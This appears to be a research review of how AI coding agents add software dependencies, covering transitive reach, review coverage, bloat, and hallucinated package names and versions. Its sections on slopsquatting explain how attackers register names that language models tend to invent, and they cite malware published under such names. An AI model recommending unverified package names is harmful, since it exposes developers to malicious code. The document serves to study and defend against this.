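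The test conditions may also have encouraged agents to write their own code instead of choosing a package. All the projects were small and new, and an agent cannot sign up for a service on the user's behalf. In one case, Fable 5's stated reason for writing its own login code was that Supabase needed an account only the user could create. The classification also has some error. Ong and Vikati used Claude Code to sort its own responses, and about 80 percent of the 50 custom picks they checked by hand were genuine.

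Lulla and Zhang have planned an experiment that should give a cleaner answer. They will give Claude Code and Codex 25 programming stages in Python and 25 in JavaScript. Every stage will include at least one choice like the one between h11 and a handwritten parser. In some runs, the agents will get no instructions about which option to prefer, so those runs would show what they do by default. Lulla and Zhang will also record whether the agents tell the user about the packages they add.

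### Whether home-made code helps the reviewer

When a task is simple, a coding agent can spare its reviewer an unfamiliar package by writing the code itself. Asked to add caching to the Python project, Sonnet 4.5 proposed a package for Redis, a widely used data store. Fable 5 instead wrote a small cache that holds results in memory and discards them after a set time. A reviewer who has never used Redis could read and judge that code, and it adds no transitive dependencies.

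Fable 5 also gave reviewers a record of what else it could have used, which they usually lack. All 16 caches it wrote came with a note naming Redis as the replacement if the project outgrew them. It named a specific product in this way in 53 of 163 cases of custom code, or about a third. The decision about the dependency may only be postponed in those projects, but the reviewer will have had time to learn about the product by the time it comes up.

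Writing authentication code instead of using a package mostly shifts the reviewer's difficulty from not knowing the package to not knowing security. In the test project that ran entirely in the user's browser, Fable 5 most often wrote its own login code and stored the details in the browser. A reviewer could follow every line and still not realise that users can alter what runs in their own browsers, so a login check there cannot protect private data on a server. Amplifying considers a home-made cache fine but advises developers to take a second look at home-made authentication.

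When an agent writes new code instead of using a published package, the reviewer also loses some outside help. Other people who use a package report its flaws and sometimes fix them, and GitHub's dependency view can then display a warning. A project's private login code is unlikely to be examined by anyone outside the project, except possibly an attacker. A reviewer who knows neither the package nor the subject may therefore be better off with a popular package than with new code.

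Code that agents write themselves can also accumulate. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) followed agents through a series of requests on the same project. They read 83.6 percent of the relevant existing code on the first request, but only 35.4 percent by the fifth. Giving them the full source of their earlier solutions barely helped. Such an agent could write a second date parser when the project already has one, and the reviewer would have to notice the duplication as well as check the code.

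### What the reviewer knew

None of these studies recorded which packages the reviewer of a pull request knew. A package's popularity is a rough substitute, since more people will have used a popular package, but a Python programmer can work on websites for years without using NumPy.

The closest evidence is about people who write code with AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to the public work of about 160,000 programmers from 2019 to 2024. For the roughly 100,000 in the United States, they compared each programmer's work at different levels of AI use. They estimated that a programmer would use 2.7 percent more new combinations of libraries at the average American level of AI use at the end of 2024, about 29 percent of functions, than with no AI. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025),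 estimated a 2.2 percent increase in new libraries.

AI use seems to be associated with trying new libraries, but the effect is small. It may come largely from writing more code, since contributions that added a library rose by 3.6 percent, the same as contributions overall.

Most of the new libraries were not obscure. When Daniotti and colleagues counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, the result barely changed. A programmer who did not know one of these libraries could often get help from a colleague or the public documentation. Almost all of the increase was among experienced programmers, who are probably better at judging an unfamiliar library.

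The data end before coding agents became common, and they describe authors instead of reviewers. The two are often the same person, though, because many projects have no independent reviewer.

Researchers could measure reviewers' familiarity in much the same way. The AIDev records include review comments and decisions, and many reviewers have years of public code on GitHub. For each package that an agent added, a program could check whether the reviewer had imported it before. This would be the first direct test of the second premise, though it would overstate how many packages were unfamiliar because it would miss private work and packages the reviewer had only read about.

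## How much unread code one approval lets in

Approving one line in the manifest lets in a package and all of its transitive dependencies, so a reviewer who has used the package for years may still have seen very little of the code that comes with it.

### Reach and dependents

We can draw a dependency network as a graph in which each package is a point, with an arrow to every package it needs directly. A package's reach is everything it brings in, which we find by following the arrows forwards. Its dependents are all the packages that rely on it, directly or through other packages, which we find by following the arrows backwards.

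In the invoicing example, the new date package needs two other packages, and one of those needs one more. The table lists all four, with invented names, sizes and maintainers (the people who can publish new versions). The invoicing program counts as a dependent.

| Package | Needs directly | Maintainers | Lines of code | Packages in its reach | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dates | zones, words | Ana, Ben | 1,200 | 3 | 1 |
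| zones | tables | Ben, Chloe | 3,000 | 1 | 2 |
| words | none | Dev | 300 | 0 | 2 |
| tables | none | Dev, Emil, Fay | 5,500 | 0 | 3 |

A package's reach is every package it needs directly, plus everything in the reach of those packages, with each package counted once. In symbols, if D(p) is the set of packages that p needs directly, then its reach R(p) is the union of {d} ∪ R(d) over every d in D(p). For example, `dates` needs `zones` and `words` directly, and `tables` is in the reach of `zones`, so the reach of `dates` is `zones`, `words` and `tables`.

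The one added line therefore lets in four packages with a total of 10,000 lines of code. It also makes the project rely on six maintainers, since Ben and Dev each appear twice. A reviewer who knows the dates package thoroughly and trusts Ana and Ben knows a quarter of the packages, 12 percent of the code and a third of the maintainers.

The addition is smaller if the project already has some of the packages. If the invoicing program already used tables through another dependency, the new line would add only three packages, 4,500 lines and three people (Ana, Ben and Chloe). The package with the most dependents is tables, although the invoicing team never chose it and their manifest doesn't list it.

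### How much comes with a real package

Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, built this kind of graph for all of npm from registry records up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. An average package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but it brought in about 80 packages in total, and about 40 maintainers could publish new versions of at least one of them. The average number of direct dependencies had been 1.3 in 2011, so a fairly small increase in direct dependencies had produced a much larger increase in the total.

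The figure of 80 may not be reliable. Across a whole registry, the average reach must equal the average number of dependents, because each pair of connected packages adds one to both totals. Zimmermann and colleagues note this, but report an average of about 230 dependents for the same year. They may have averaged the two figures over different sets of packages.

Packages also vary widely around the average. Popular npm packages relied on about 20 maintainers on average, half as many as packages in general. Only around 30 percent of the 10,000 most popular relied on more than ten, while 643 relied on more than a hundred. Some popular packages don't depend on any others. One example is moment, which handles dates, so an agent that chose it for a JavaScript project would have added only one package.

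The more recent *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compares 50 popular packages from each of ten registries, using each registry's own tools to find all their dependencies. The table shows six of the ten registries. The ratio is the number of transitive dependencies per direct dependency.

| Registry | Average direct dependencies | Average transitive dependencies | Average ratio | Median ratio |
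|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | 30.9 | 52.8 | 4.32 | 0.96 |
| Maven Central (Java) | 5.4 | 74.9 | 24.70 | 4.00 |
| Go Modules (Go) | 7.7 | 27.3 | 4.48 | 1.67 |
| crates.io (Rust) | 13.7 | 15.1 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| PyPI (Python) | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| CocoaPods (Apple devices) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The medians are far below the averages for npm and Maven because a few packages bring in hundreds of others. The largest npm package in the sample needed 785, while 40 percent of the npm packages needed none. Arafat thinks Python's large standard library helps keep the Python numbers low. A Java reviewer has the hardest job, because two manifests of the same length could bring in very different amounts of code. The number of direct dependencies in Java barely predicted the number of transitive ones (rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.91 for PyPI).

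It is hard to say whether npm packages bring in more other packages than they did in 2018. Arafat's total of about 84 is close to the earlier 80, but it includes tools that only a package's own developers install, which Zimmermann and colleagues left out. It also comes from 50 popular packages instead of the whole registry. In the newer data, popular Java packages bring in about as many others, so npm is not a special case. Neither Arafat's study nor the other recent ones described below repeats the count of maintainers that a user has to trust.

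*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 1,077,946 npm packages from a September 2023 snapshot. About 39 percent had no dependencies, and 21.6 percent had a known security flaw somewhere among the packages they brought in. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that up to 40 percent of packages relied on code with a publicly known flaw, but they counted only flaws that had no fix yet, so the lower figure of 21.6 percent is not good evidence of improvement.

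Robinson and colleagues also found that the median time from the first vulnerable release to a flaw's publication in the public databases was about five years and eleven months. GitHub's dependency view can't show a flaw that nobody has published, so a clean result for a large set of packages is less reassuring than it looks.

### Whether anyone else has reviewed it

The reviewer might reasonably rely on package maintainers. The essay *transitive trust* (2026) argues that even a package that brings in 800 others can work well, because the maintainers at every step have mostly picked sensible dependencies and looked after them. Ben presumably knew something about the tables package when he made zones depend on it. On this view, the reviewer needs to judge only the first package, because its maintainers have taken care of the ones it depends on directly. The essay adds that nobody designed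 this network of trust or audited it as a whole.

Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, tested part of this by asking whether a second person had looked at changes to popular packages. They took the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and examined the latest ten updates of each, as of the end of 2021. (Some packages had fewer than ten.)

The tool Depdive downloads the old and new versions of a package from the registry and finds the package's source repository, where its developers keep and edit the code. It then compares the package with the repository and separately lists any file in the new version that is missing from the repository and any changed line with no matching change there, because it cannot trace who wrote or reviewed them.

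For the remaining lines, Depdive finds the commit, a recorded set of changes with a named author, that added or removed each one. It counts a commit as reviewed if GitHub has a record of a review, if one person opened the pull request and another merged it, if one person wrote the change and another committed it, or if there is evidence that one of two outside review tools was used. The update's code review coverage is the share of its changed lines that come from reviewed commits.

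| | crates.io (Rust) | npm | PyPI | RubyGems (Ruby) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median code review coverage of an update | 42.9% | 5.9% | 52.7% | 31.0% | 27.2% |
| Updates fully reviewed | 14.5% | 1.2% | 24.3% | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| Updates with no reviewed changes | 32.9% | 48.9% | 30.0% | 31.3% | 36.5% |
| Packages with every studied update fully reviewed | 11.9% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
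| Updates containing files absent from the source repository | 1.9% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 20.1% |

Across the four registries, 52.5 percent of updates were only partly reviewed. Coverage tended to be either very high or very low. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that in many small projects the maintainers check what outsiders send them but not one another's work. Packages from large organisations such as Google were more likely to have every update fully reviewed.

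Because some files are absent from the source repository, a careful reviewer who reads a package's code on GitHub may not be reading the code the project will install. Most of these files probably have an innocent explanation. For example, many npm packages contain JavaScript generated from another language, and many Python packages contain files generated from C or C++ code. But Imtiaz and Williams note that attackers have used differences between the repository and the registry to slip in malicious code.

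Some of the coverage figures may be too high. About 40 percent of the commits that Depdive counted as reviewed qualified only because a second person had merged or committed them, and that person may not have read them carefully. Other figures may be too low, since Depdive misses most reviews that happen outside GitHub. It also counts changes to documentation and settings, which many maintainers don't think need a review. Imtiaz and Williams sent results to maintainers, and 83 percent of the 96 who replied agreed fully or partly with the analysis of their own package.

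Depdive also failed on about a quarter of the selected updates, mostly because the developers had not marked which commit each release came from. Eight maintainers objected that the measure made no sense for them because they worked alone, and the sole author of a small package may know its code very well without a review. Still, a reviewer who assumes that a second person has already checked the code in popular packages would often be wrong. The data are five years old, and coding agents may have changed how much maintainers review since then.

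### Reviewers who know the named package

The third premise was that reviewers cannot judge unfamiliar packages from what the review shows. These measurements suggest that reviewers who know the package named in the manifest have much the same problem, at least when that package depends on many others.

A programmer's experience with a package is better evidence that it does its job than that everything it depends on is secure. Someone who has used the dates package for years has been running its dependencies (zones, words and tables) for just as long, and has good reason to think that they work together. That experience does not tell them who can publish the next version of tables, whether its maintainers still fix problems, or what changed in its latest release.

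Imagining a better-informed colleague helped earlier to separate unfamiliar choices from other difficulties. Here, a colleague who knows the date package well has probably not read the code of tables either. If neither of them can judge that code, the reviewer's unfamiliarity with the date package is not the reason. The same would be true if a person had chosen the package. Finding a reviewer who knows the date package would solve only part of the problem, and in Java it might be a small part.

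For the same reason, the breadth of an agent's knowledge doesn't explain all of this unread code. An agent affects the amount mainly through how often it adds packages and which ones it prefers. Researchers have observed a preference for popular packages, and this may even help, since popular npm packages relied on about half as many maintainers as the average package.

### Code that never runs

Counting packages may overstate the danger, because a project often uses only a small part of what it installs. Liu, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and removing bloated dependencies in CommonJS packages*, measured this for 91 npm packages built to run on servers. They ran each package's tests while recording which files the computer opened. They then removed every dependency that had none of its files opened and ran the tests again.

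Of the 50,488 installed dependencies, 50.6 percent were unnecessary, and all the tests still passed without them. The share was 13.8 percent for direct dependencies and 51.3 percent for indirect ones, so most of the unnecessary dependencies were the indirect ones that a reviewer is least likely to see. Removing 120 direct dependencies also removed 4,167 indirect ones, or about 35 for each direct one. Even without the unnecessary dependencies, the packages still had an average of about 274, down from about 555.

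*A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020) found that 75.1 percent of the dependencies of 9,639 Java packages were unnecessary, most of them transitive. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies* (2021) found that 84.3 percent of unnecessary dependencies were already unnecessary when they were added. A reviewer with a tool that detects unnecessary dependencies could therefore have caught most of them at the pull request.

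Much of the code inside a package may also be unused. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes an experiment in which Soto-Valero and colleagues removed 68 percent of the compiled code in a set of Java libraries without affecting the tasks they ran. But when they put the trimmed libraries into 988 projects that used the originals, 19 percent of the projects no longer compiled or passed their tests, so code that is unused in one project's tests may still be necessary in another project.

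If code never runs, an accidental flaw in it usually does no harm. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that, in 12 Go projects, an average of 74.4 percent of security warnings concerned code that the project never called or that was not in the finished program. Even flawed code that a program could call may be harmless in practice. *SCARVA* (2026) gives the example of the database MongoDB, which includes a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli but never uses it under default settings.

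Idle code is much less reassuring if someone has planted it, because an attacker will naturally put harmful code where it is likely to run. As Zimmermann and colleagues explain, an npm package's install script runs with all the permissions of the person installing it, even if the project never calls the package. Once a program does load a package, JavaScript gives that package the same powers as the rest of the program.

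Many packages are also tiny, so 80 packages may contain less code than a reader would expect. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) classifies 17.92 percent of npm packages as trivial. A reviewer could read one of these in minutes. However, trivial packages had about as many vulnerabilities as other packages, and each has a maintainer who can replace its contents.

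### A few packages carry most of the risk

To a large extent, the same few packages keep turning up, which leaves a reviewer less to learn. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) models how better or worse maintenance of each package would affect the rest of PyPI. It scores maintenance from 0 to 10 and multiplies the change in a package's score by the number of packages that rely on it, counting the package itself. Only 730 of the 718,750 packages, about 0.1 percent, accounted for roughly 80 percent of the total effect. The model covers maintenance, not attacks, but the effects of both spread through the same dependencies.

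Known flaws are concentrated too. Robinson and colleagues counted 2,150,104 cases of a known flaw among the dependencies of the npm packages they studied, and 23 flaws accounted for half of those cases. Fixing a few widely used packages would therefore help many projects, if they installed the fixed versions.

An experienced Python programmer will recognise many of the packages that turn up most often. According to the essay *showing our work* (2026), python-dateutil, the date package that offered the good solution in one of Singla and colleagues' test tasks, is one of several with between 90,000 and 200,000 dependents each on PyPI. With so many users, somebody is likely to notice if a package like that stops working, so a reviewer who finds it in a lock file has less reason to worry than the number of packages alone would suggest.

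Even a popular package may have few maintainers. Tsakpinis and colleagues classified 42.6 percent of their 730 packages as having a single maintainer. That figure is probably too high, because they assumed one maintainer whenever the repository belonged to an individual's account. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that more than half of the npm registry depended on packages from just 20 maintainers, so an attacker who stole a few of these accounts could harm a large part of the registry.

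An attacker doesn't need one of the most popular packages either. In April 2018, a few months before its malicious release, event-stream had 5,466 dependents, and 1,165 other packages had at least as many. A reviewer who had learned the names of the few hundred most important packages might well not have recognized it.

Concentration makes it more practical to vet the important packages on everyone's behalf. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the 300 most influential npm packages would halve the number of unvetted packages in an average installation, and vetting 1,500 would cut it to a tenth. The work would never be finished, though, because maintainers keep publishing new versions. One new release of each of the top 400 packages would contain more than 100,000 changed lines, far more than one project's reviewer could read.

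## Packages that language models invent

Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. Whether a package exists is one of the few things a program can easily check about a model's knowledge of packages, by looking up the name in a registry. It is much harder to measure whether a model is right about other details, such as how a date parser handles unusual inputs.

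Package hallucination is also a security problem. In slopsquatting, someone registers a package under a name that language models tend to invent, so an installation that would have failed fetches that person's code instead. *Slopsquatting* (2025), Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, credits the word to Seth Larson. The word is a play on typosquatting, which exploits people's typing mistakes.

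Models can invent package names even for subjects on which they can name real packages. In an example from *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered one request with both real and invented packages. It could not reliably distinguish the real packages from names that sounded suitable. Agents may still be able to name more real packages than their reviewers can, which is the first premise, but their range looks wider than it is because some of the packages they name don't exist.

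### Two ways to count

The rate per mention is the share of packages a model names that are invented, counting repeats. The rate per answer is the share of answers that name at least one invented package. The total number of answers includes refusals and answers that name no packages.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Six answers name no packages, and the other four name two each. Two of the eight packages are invented. The table shows that the rate of invented packages per answer depends on where the invented names appear and how many answers are refusals, while the rate per mention stays the same.

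| Case | Rate per mention | Rate per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented names are in one answer | 2 of 8, or 25% | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| The invented names are in two different answers | 2 of 8, or 25% | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Both are in one answer, and the model also refuses ten more questions | 2 of 8, or 25% | 1 of 20, or 5% |

The rate per mention is better for judging how far to trust a name the model has given, and the rate per answer is better for estimating how often users will run into invented names.

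### Models from 2024

Later work usually builds on a study by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

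Spracklen and colleagues searched each sample's output for installation commands to find out which packages it needed. They also asked the model that wrote the code which packages the code required and, separately, which packages the original task required. They then compared every name with the full package lists from PyPI and npm as of January 2024.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7 percent) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open models, which anyone can download and run. All three commercial models were from OpenAI, so the 5.2 percent may not apply to other companies' models of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate of any model, 3.59 percent.

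Many of the invented names recurred. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none of them for 39 percent. Recurring names are more useful to an attacker. However, different models seldom invented the same names, and 81 percent of the distinct names came from only one of the 16 models.

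Models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent more of them. The models that invented packages least often mostly kept to a smaller set of well-known ones. This is only a correlation between models, and the weaker models may have been worse at everything. But it suggests that agents' preference for popular packages may also make them less likely to invent one.

The models could also sometimes recognise their own mistakes. When Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked which were valid, three of the four were right more than 75 percent of the time. A reviewer who asks the agent whether a package exists may therefore get a useful but unreliable answer.

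Other figures from this period are much higher. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (Lanyado, 2024) reported a rate of 24.2 percent for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 4.05 percent. Lanyado does not define the percentage, but an earlier test by Lanyado counted questions instead of packages, so different units may explain part of the gap.

### Models from 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The study's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all the numbers in earlier versions.

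| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention and the best rate per answer, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts or returned no usable code. It therefore ranks as the least or the most reliable of the five models depending on which rate is used.

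The rates also depend on the task. Across the five models, they ranged from 2.3 to 3.1 percent of mentions on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, and from 4.8 to 5.4 percent on the two sets of tasks that a language model had written. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

Churilov concludes that these models are about as reliable as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from installation commands and import statements in the answers and did not ask the models follow-up questions. Spracklen and colleagues collected almost four package names per sample, compared with about 0.7 per answer in Churilov's study. Asking a model to list packages may lead it to invent more of them, so these figures may not show whether the best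 models have improved or worsened.

The evidence is clearer that at least one open model has caught up with the commercial ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the newer study, invents packages at a rate within the range of the commercial models, whereas even the best open model in 2024 had a rate of 13.63 percent.

### How to tell that a package does not exist

Earlier versions of Churilov's study compared the package names that models produced with saved package lists from 2025. A package published after the lists were made but before the models ran would count as invented. A program that looks up every imported name in the registry may also count correct code as a mistake, because a Python package can have different names for installing and importing. Programmers install pillow, for example, but import it as PIL.

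For the fourth version, Churilov checked the names against the live registries in November 2026, using two methods for each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. If a package did exist, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. Packages older than the answer counted as real, and newer ones counted as invented names that someone had since registered.

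The new checks and a filter for import names lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions Churilov removed, 189 were correct imports of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Most of the remaining 12 were uncertain.

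The filter includes only about 1,157 common import names, so it probably still counts some correct but rarer imports as invented. The study also does not cover manifests such as requirements.txt.

### Names that several models share

All five models invented 104 package names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are fewer than 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct names that Churilov counts as invented, but they account for about 42 percent of all mentions of invented packages. More than half of the 104 differ from a real package's name by one character, so a reviewer could easily misread one in a manifest.

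Models from four companies may share these errors because they learned from similar public material. Churilov suggests that tutorials and posts often call a package by an informal name, which the models then repeat as the name to install. Better training at one company would not remove that material from the web.

Attackers cannot register some invented names. Four of the shared npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, and nobody else can publish under it. PyPI also forbids some names.

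### Agents that can look a package up

All five of the models Churilov tested are older than today's strongest, and none could look up a package before answering, as a coding agent usually can. If the date package in the invoicing example didn't exist, the agent would get an error when it tried to install it and would have to choose again. Most invented names therefore probably never reach a reviewer, so Churilov's rates don't measure the share of pull requests that contain one.

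There seems to be no study of similar size on agents with access to a registry. In a small first test, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to ordinary models, then gave the ten tasks that produced the most invented names to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, an AI code editor. The agents invented roughly half as many names as the models did on their own. Cursor, which had extra tools for searching documentation and the web, did best but still invented a few.

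These tasks were unusually hard because they required the latest libraries. Several were also unfair because they named libraries that could not be found on PyPI, and an agent that followed such an instruction was counted as having invented the package. The extra tools that Park lists for Cursor also search documentation and the web, which is different from checking whether a package name exists on PyPI.

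Some newer evidence concerns code repositories rather than packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding assistants to download a popular repository by name. In sets of 20 trials, the assistants went to an invented address 35 to 100 percent of the time, so internet access alone does not prevent such mistakes.

### Invented version numbers

A model can also name a real package but invent the version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to answer 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and write a version number beside each imported library. In 2,998 of 26,691 library uses (11 percent), the version they gave did not exist on PyPI. Nearly all of these were plausible numbers that followed the library's usual pattern. For example, the image-processing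 package opencv-python has versions like 4.8.0.74, but several models shortened this to 4.8.0, which does not exist.

Models sometimes guessed a real version number. Six models specified NumPy 2.2.5, which came out in April 2025, although their training data ended in January 2025 or earlier. They presumably extrapolated from earlier version numbers. Version 2.2.5 would install normally, but the models' training data could not have included any information about its contents.

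The 11 percent may not apply to agents' pull requests. When Wang and colleagues asked models for a manifest instead of notes beside the imports, most models left out most of the version numbers. GPT-5.4 gave one for only 6 percent of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* found that agents working in real projects specified a version in 75 percent of cases when they added a dependency. The agents may have copied many of those numbers from the package manager instead of guessing them.

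Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* (2026) reports a higher figure. Sonatype gave GPT-5 the current versions of 36,870 packages from business applications and asked which version of each to upgrade to. GPT-5 recommended a version that did not exist in 10,235 cases, or 27.76 percent. This task was harder than writing new code because the model had to know about recent releases and could not look them up. Sonatype sells a service that supplies this information to agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

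GPT-5's stated confidence predicted these errors well. The model invented 1.7 percent of the versions it recommended with high confidence, 19 percent of those with medium confidence and 47 percent of those with low confidence. However, it was highly confident in fewer than 4 percent of its recommendations, so a reviewer who accepted only those without checking would still have had to check more than 96 percent.

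Sonatype's follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* (2026), found that newer models invented far fewer versions. Across seven models and about 37,000 packages, the rate of invented versions fell from roughly one in four for the older models to about 6 percent for the best. Over the same period, the share of packages for which models advised no change rose from about 17 to 33 percent. Sonatype argues that the models became more cautious instead of learning more about versions.

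The rate of invention fell by about 19 percentage points, and advice to change nothing rose by about 16. The rise in that advice could explain most of the improvement, but only if the models gave it mainly where they would otherwise have guessed wrong. Even then, a model that doesn't guess when it is likely to be wrong is more useful to a reviewer than one that always gives a version number, though some packages keep known security flaws that an upgrade would have fixed.

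Sonatype also ran what may be the closest test of an agent with registry access. It gave GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model, a tool for looking up available versions that it could use when it chose. On 397 difficult packages, the tool cut the share of invented versions from 88.9 to 6.8 percent. The drop looks larger than it would on ordinary packages, because Sonatype deliberately included about 220 cases that this model had already got wrong. Still, GPT-5 Nano with the tool did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, which invented 32 percent on the same packages without it. This suggests that the ability to look things up matters more here than the size of the model.

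An invented version is usually less dangerous than an invented package because only the package's own maintainers can publish the missing version. Until they do, the installation fails. Real but outdated versions may do more harm because they install without error. In Wang and colleagues' main test, 37 to 56 percent of tasks, depending on the model, included a version with a known flaw. Those rates are high partly because the study covered only libraries with at least one recorded flaw.

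### When someone registers an invented name

Lanyado tested whether people would install a package whose name models had invented. Several models kept recommending the wrong installation command for a real tool, and nobody had registered the package name in that command. Lanyado uploaded an empty, harmless package under the name and counted more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

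*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count of more than 15,000 downloads and notes that nobody knows how many resulted from AI-generated code. Several large companies used or recommended the package in their repositories, so people could have copied the mistake from there. The test is good evidence that people will download a package with a wrong but plausible name, but weaker evidence that language models cause them to do so.

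Few people seem to have registered the names that the newer models invent. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1 percent, had become real packages within roughly six months. One contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which may include ordinary packages whose developers chose the same name by coincidence.

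The list of 104 shared names had become public by accident at the end of April 2026, so Churilov could test whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names, or about 1 percent of each group. But because the groups were small, the study could reliably have detected only a rise to around 10 percent, so it rules out a rush to register the names but not a modest increase.

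The models also suggested at least 23 names under which someone had previously published malware. The registries had removed the malicious packages, and npm had replaced 13 of them with placeholders. Unlike ordinary invented names, these once belonged to real packages. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues matched only 0.17 percent of invented names to packages that had been deleted from PyPI.

It is hard to say how many attackers are already slopsquatting on purpose. The security company Aikido reports malicious packages whose names fit the pattern, but says it can't prove what the attackers intended. An attacker might have chosen the same name to catch typing mistakes, or because it sounded useful.

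### What a reviewer can catch without knowing the package

By November 2026, 2,257 of Churilov's 2,282 invented names still did not exist. A reviewer can catch such a name without knowing anything about packages, because both the package manager and a search of the registry will show that it doesn't exist. Software can automate these checks, and tools such as *PackMonitor* (2026) are designed to prevent the model from writing invented names.

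For the other 25 names, the same check would now be misleading. The package manager would install the package without an error, and GitHub's dependency view might show nothing wrong. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider checking names against a list of existing packages a superficial remedy. Someone can register an invented name and make the package real, but it did not exist when the model generated the name.

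An invented package's name may even reassure the reviewer, because a model tends to invent names that suit the task and follow the usual conventions. An invented package for handling dates, for example, would probably have a name that suggests dates.

A colleague who knows the field might notice that they have never heard of the package, or that a well-known framework has no official add-on by that name. By the earlier test, the registered name is therefore an unfamiliar choice, whereas the unregistered one was just an error. But the colleague can't know every new package, so they would have to check who published it, when it appeared and what the code does. A rule against all new packages with few users would also block many legitimate ones.

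Suppose the date package in the invoicing example had first appeared on the registry three weeks earlier and no other project used it. The reviewer would have good reason to ask the agent where it had found the package, but the new line in the manifest would look the same as if the package had existed for ten years.

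## How reviewers judge packages they do not know

Programmers had to judge unfamiliar packages long before coding agents existed, and most did so without reading the code. They asked colleagues, tried the package out, or relied on proxy signals, which are easily seen facts, such as download counts or an author's reputation, used in place of examining the code. These habits help test the third premise, that reviewers can't judge an unknown package from what the review shows. They also suggest how much agents change, because an agent can't undermine code inspection where programmers weren't already doing it.

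### How often developers read the code

*Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 developers who had worked on widely used packages for the programming language Rust. Only 24 percent said they always or often review the incoming code before adding or updating a package.

In written answers, 29 respondents said that reviewing everything is too hard because a project has many dependencies, which bring in more of their own. Thirty-two said that their own project or the particular package didn't need review, as with a toy program. The same number trusted Rust's community and tools to catch problems, though some suspected that this trust was misplaced. Nine said that nobody should expect such work from volunteers without a support contract, and five thought malicious code was too rare to justify the effort.

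The 24 percent may understate how carefully people look at a new package, because the question covered additions and updates together, and 28 respondents said they pay more attention when they add a package. Forty-four respondents do less than a full review but still skim the changes, for example by reading the changelog, a plain-language list of what is new in a version.

Reputation influenced more people than reading did. Fifty-one percent said the reputation of a package's contributors always or often influences how carefully they review, and 50 percent said the same of their familiarity with the contributors' past work. When Hamer and colleagues asked what else mattered, people most often mentioned the package's popularity (52 mentions), followed by how the project would use the package (27).

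Only 29 percent of respondents always or often look at who wrote or reviewed the incoming changes. Some may already know who runs the packages they use, but reputation can't influence someone who never finds out whose code it is. Most respondents who never review the code don't use these signals as a substitute. Of that group, 72 percent don't look at the contributors and 68 percent don't consider reputation.

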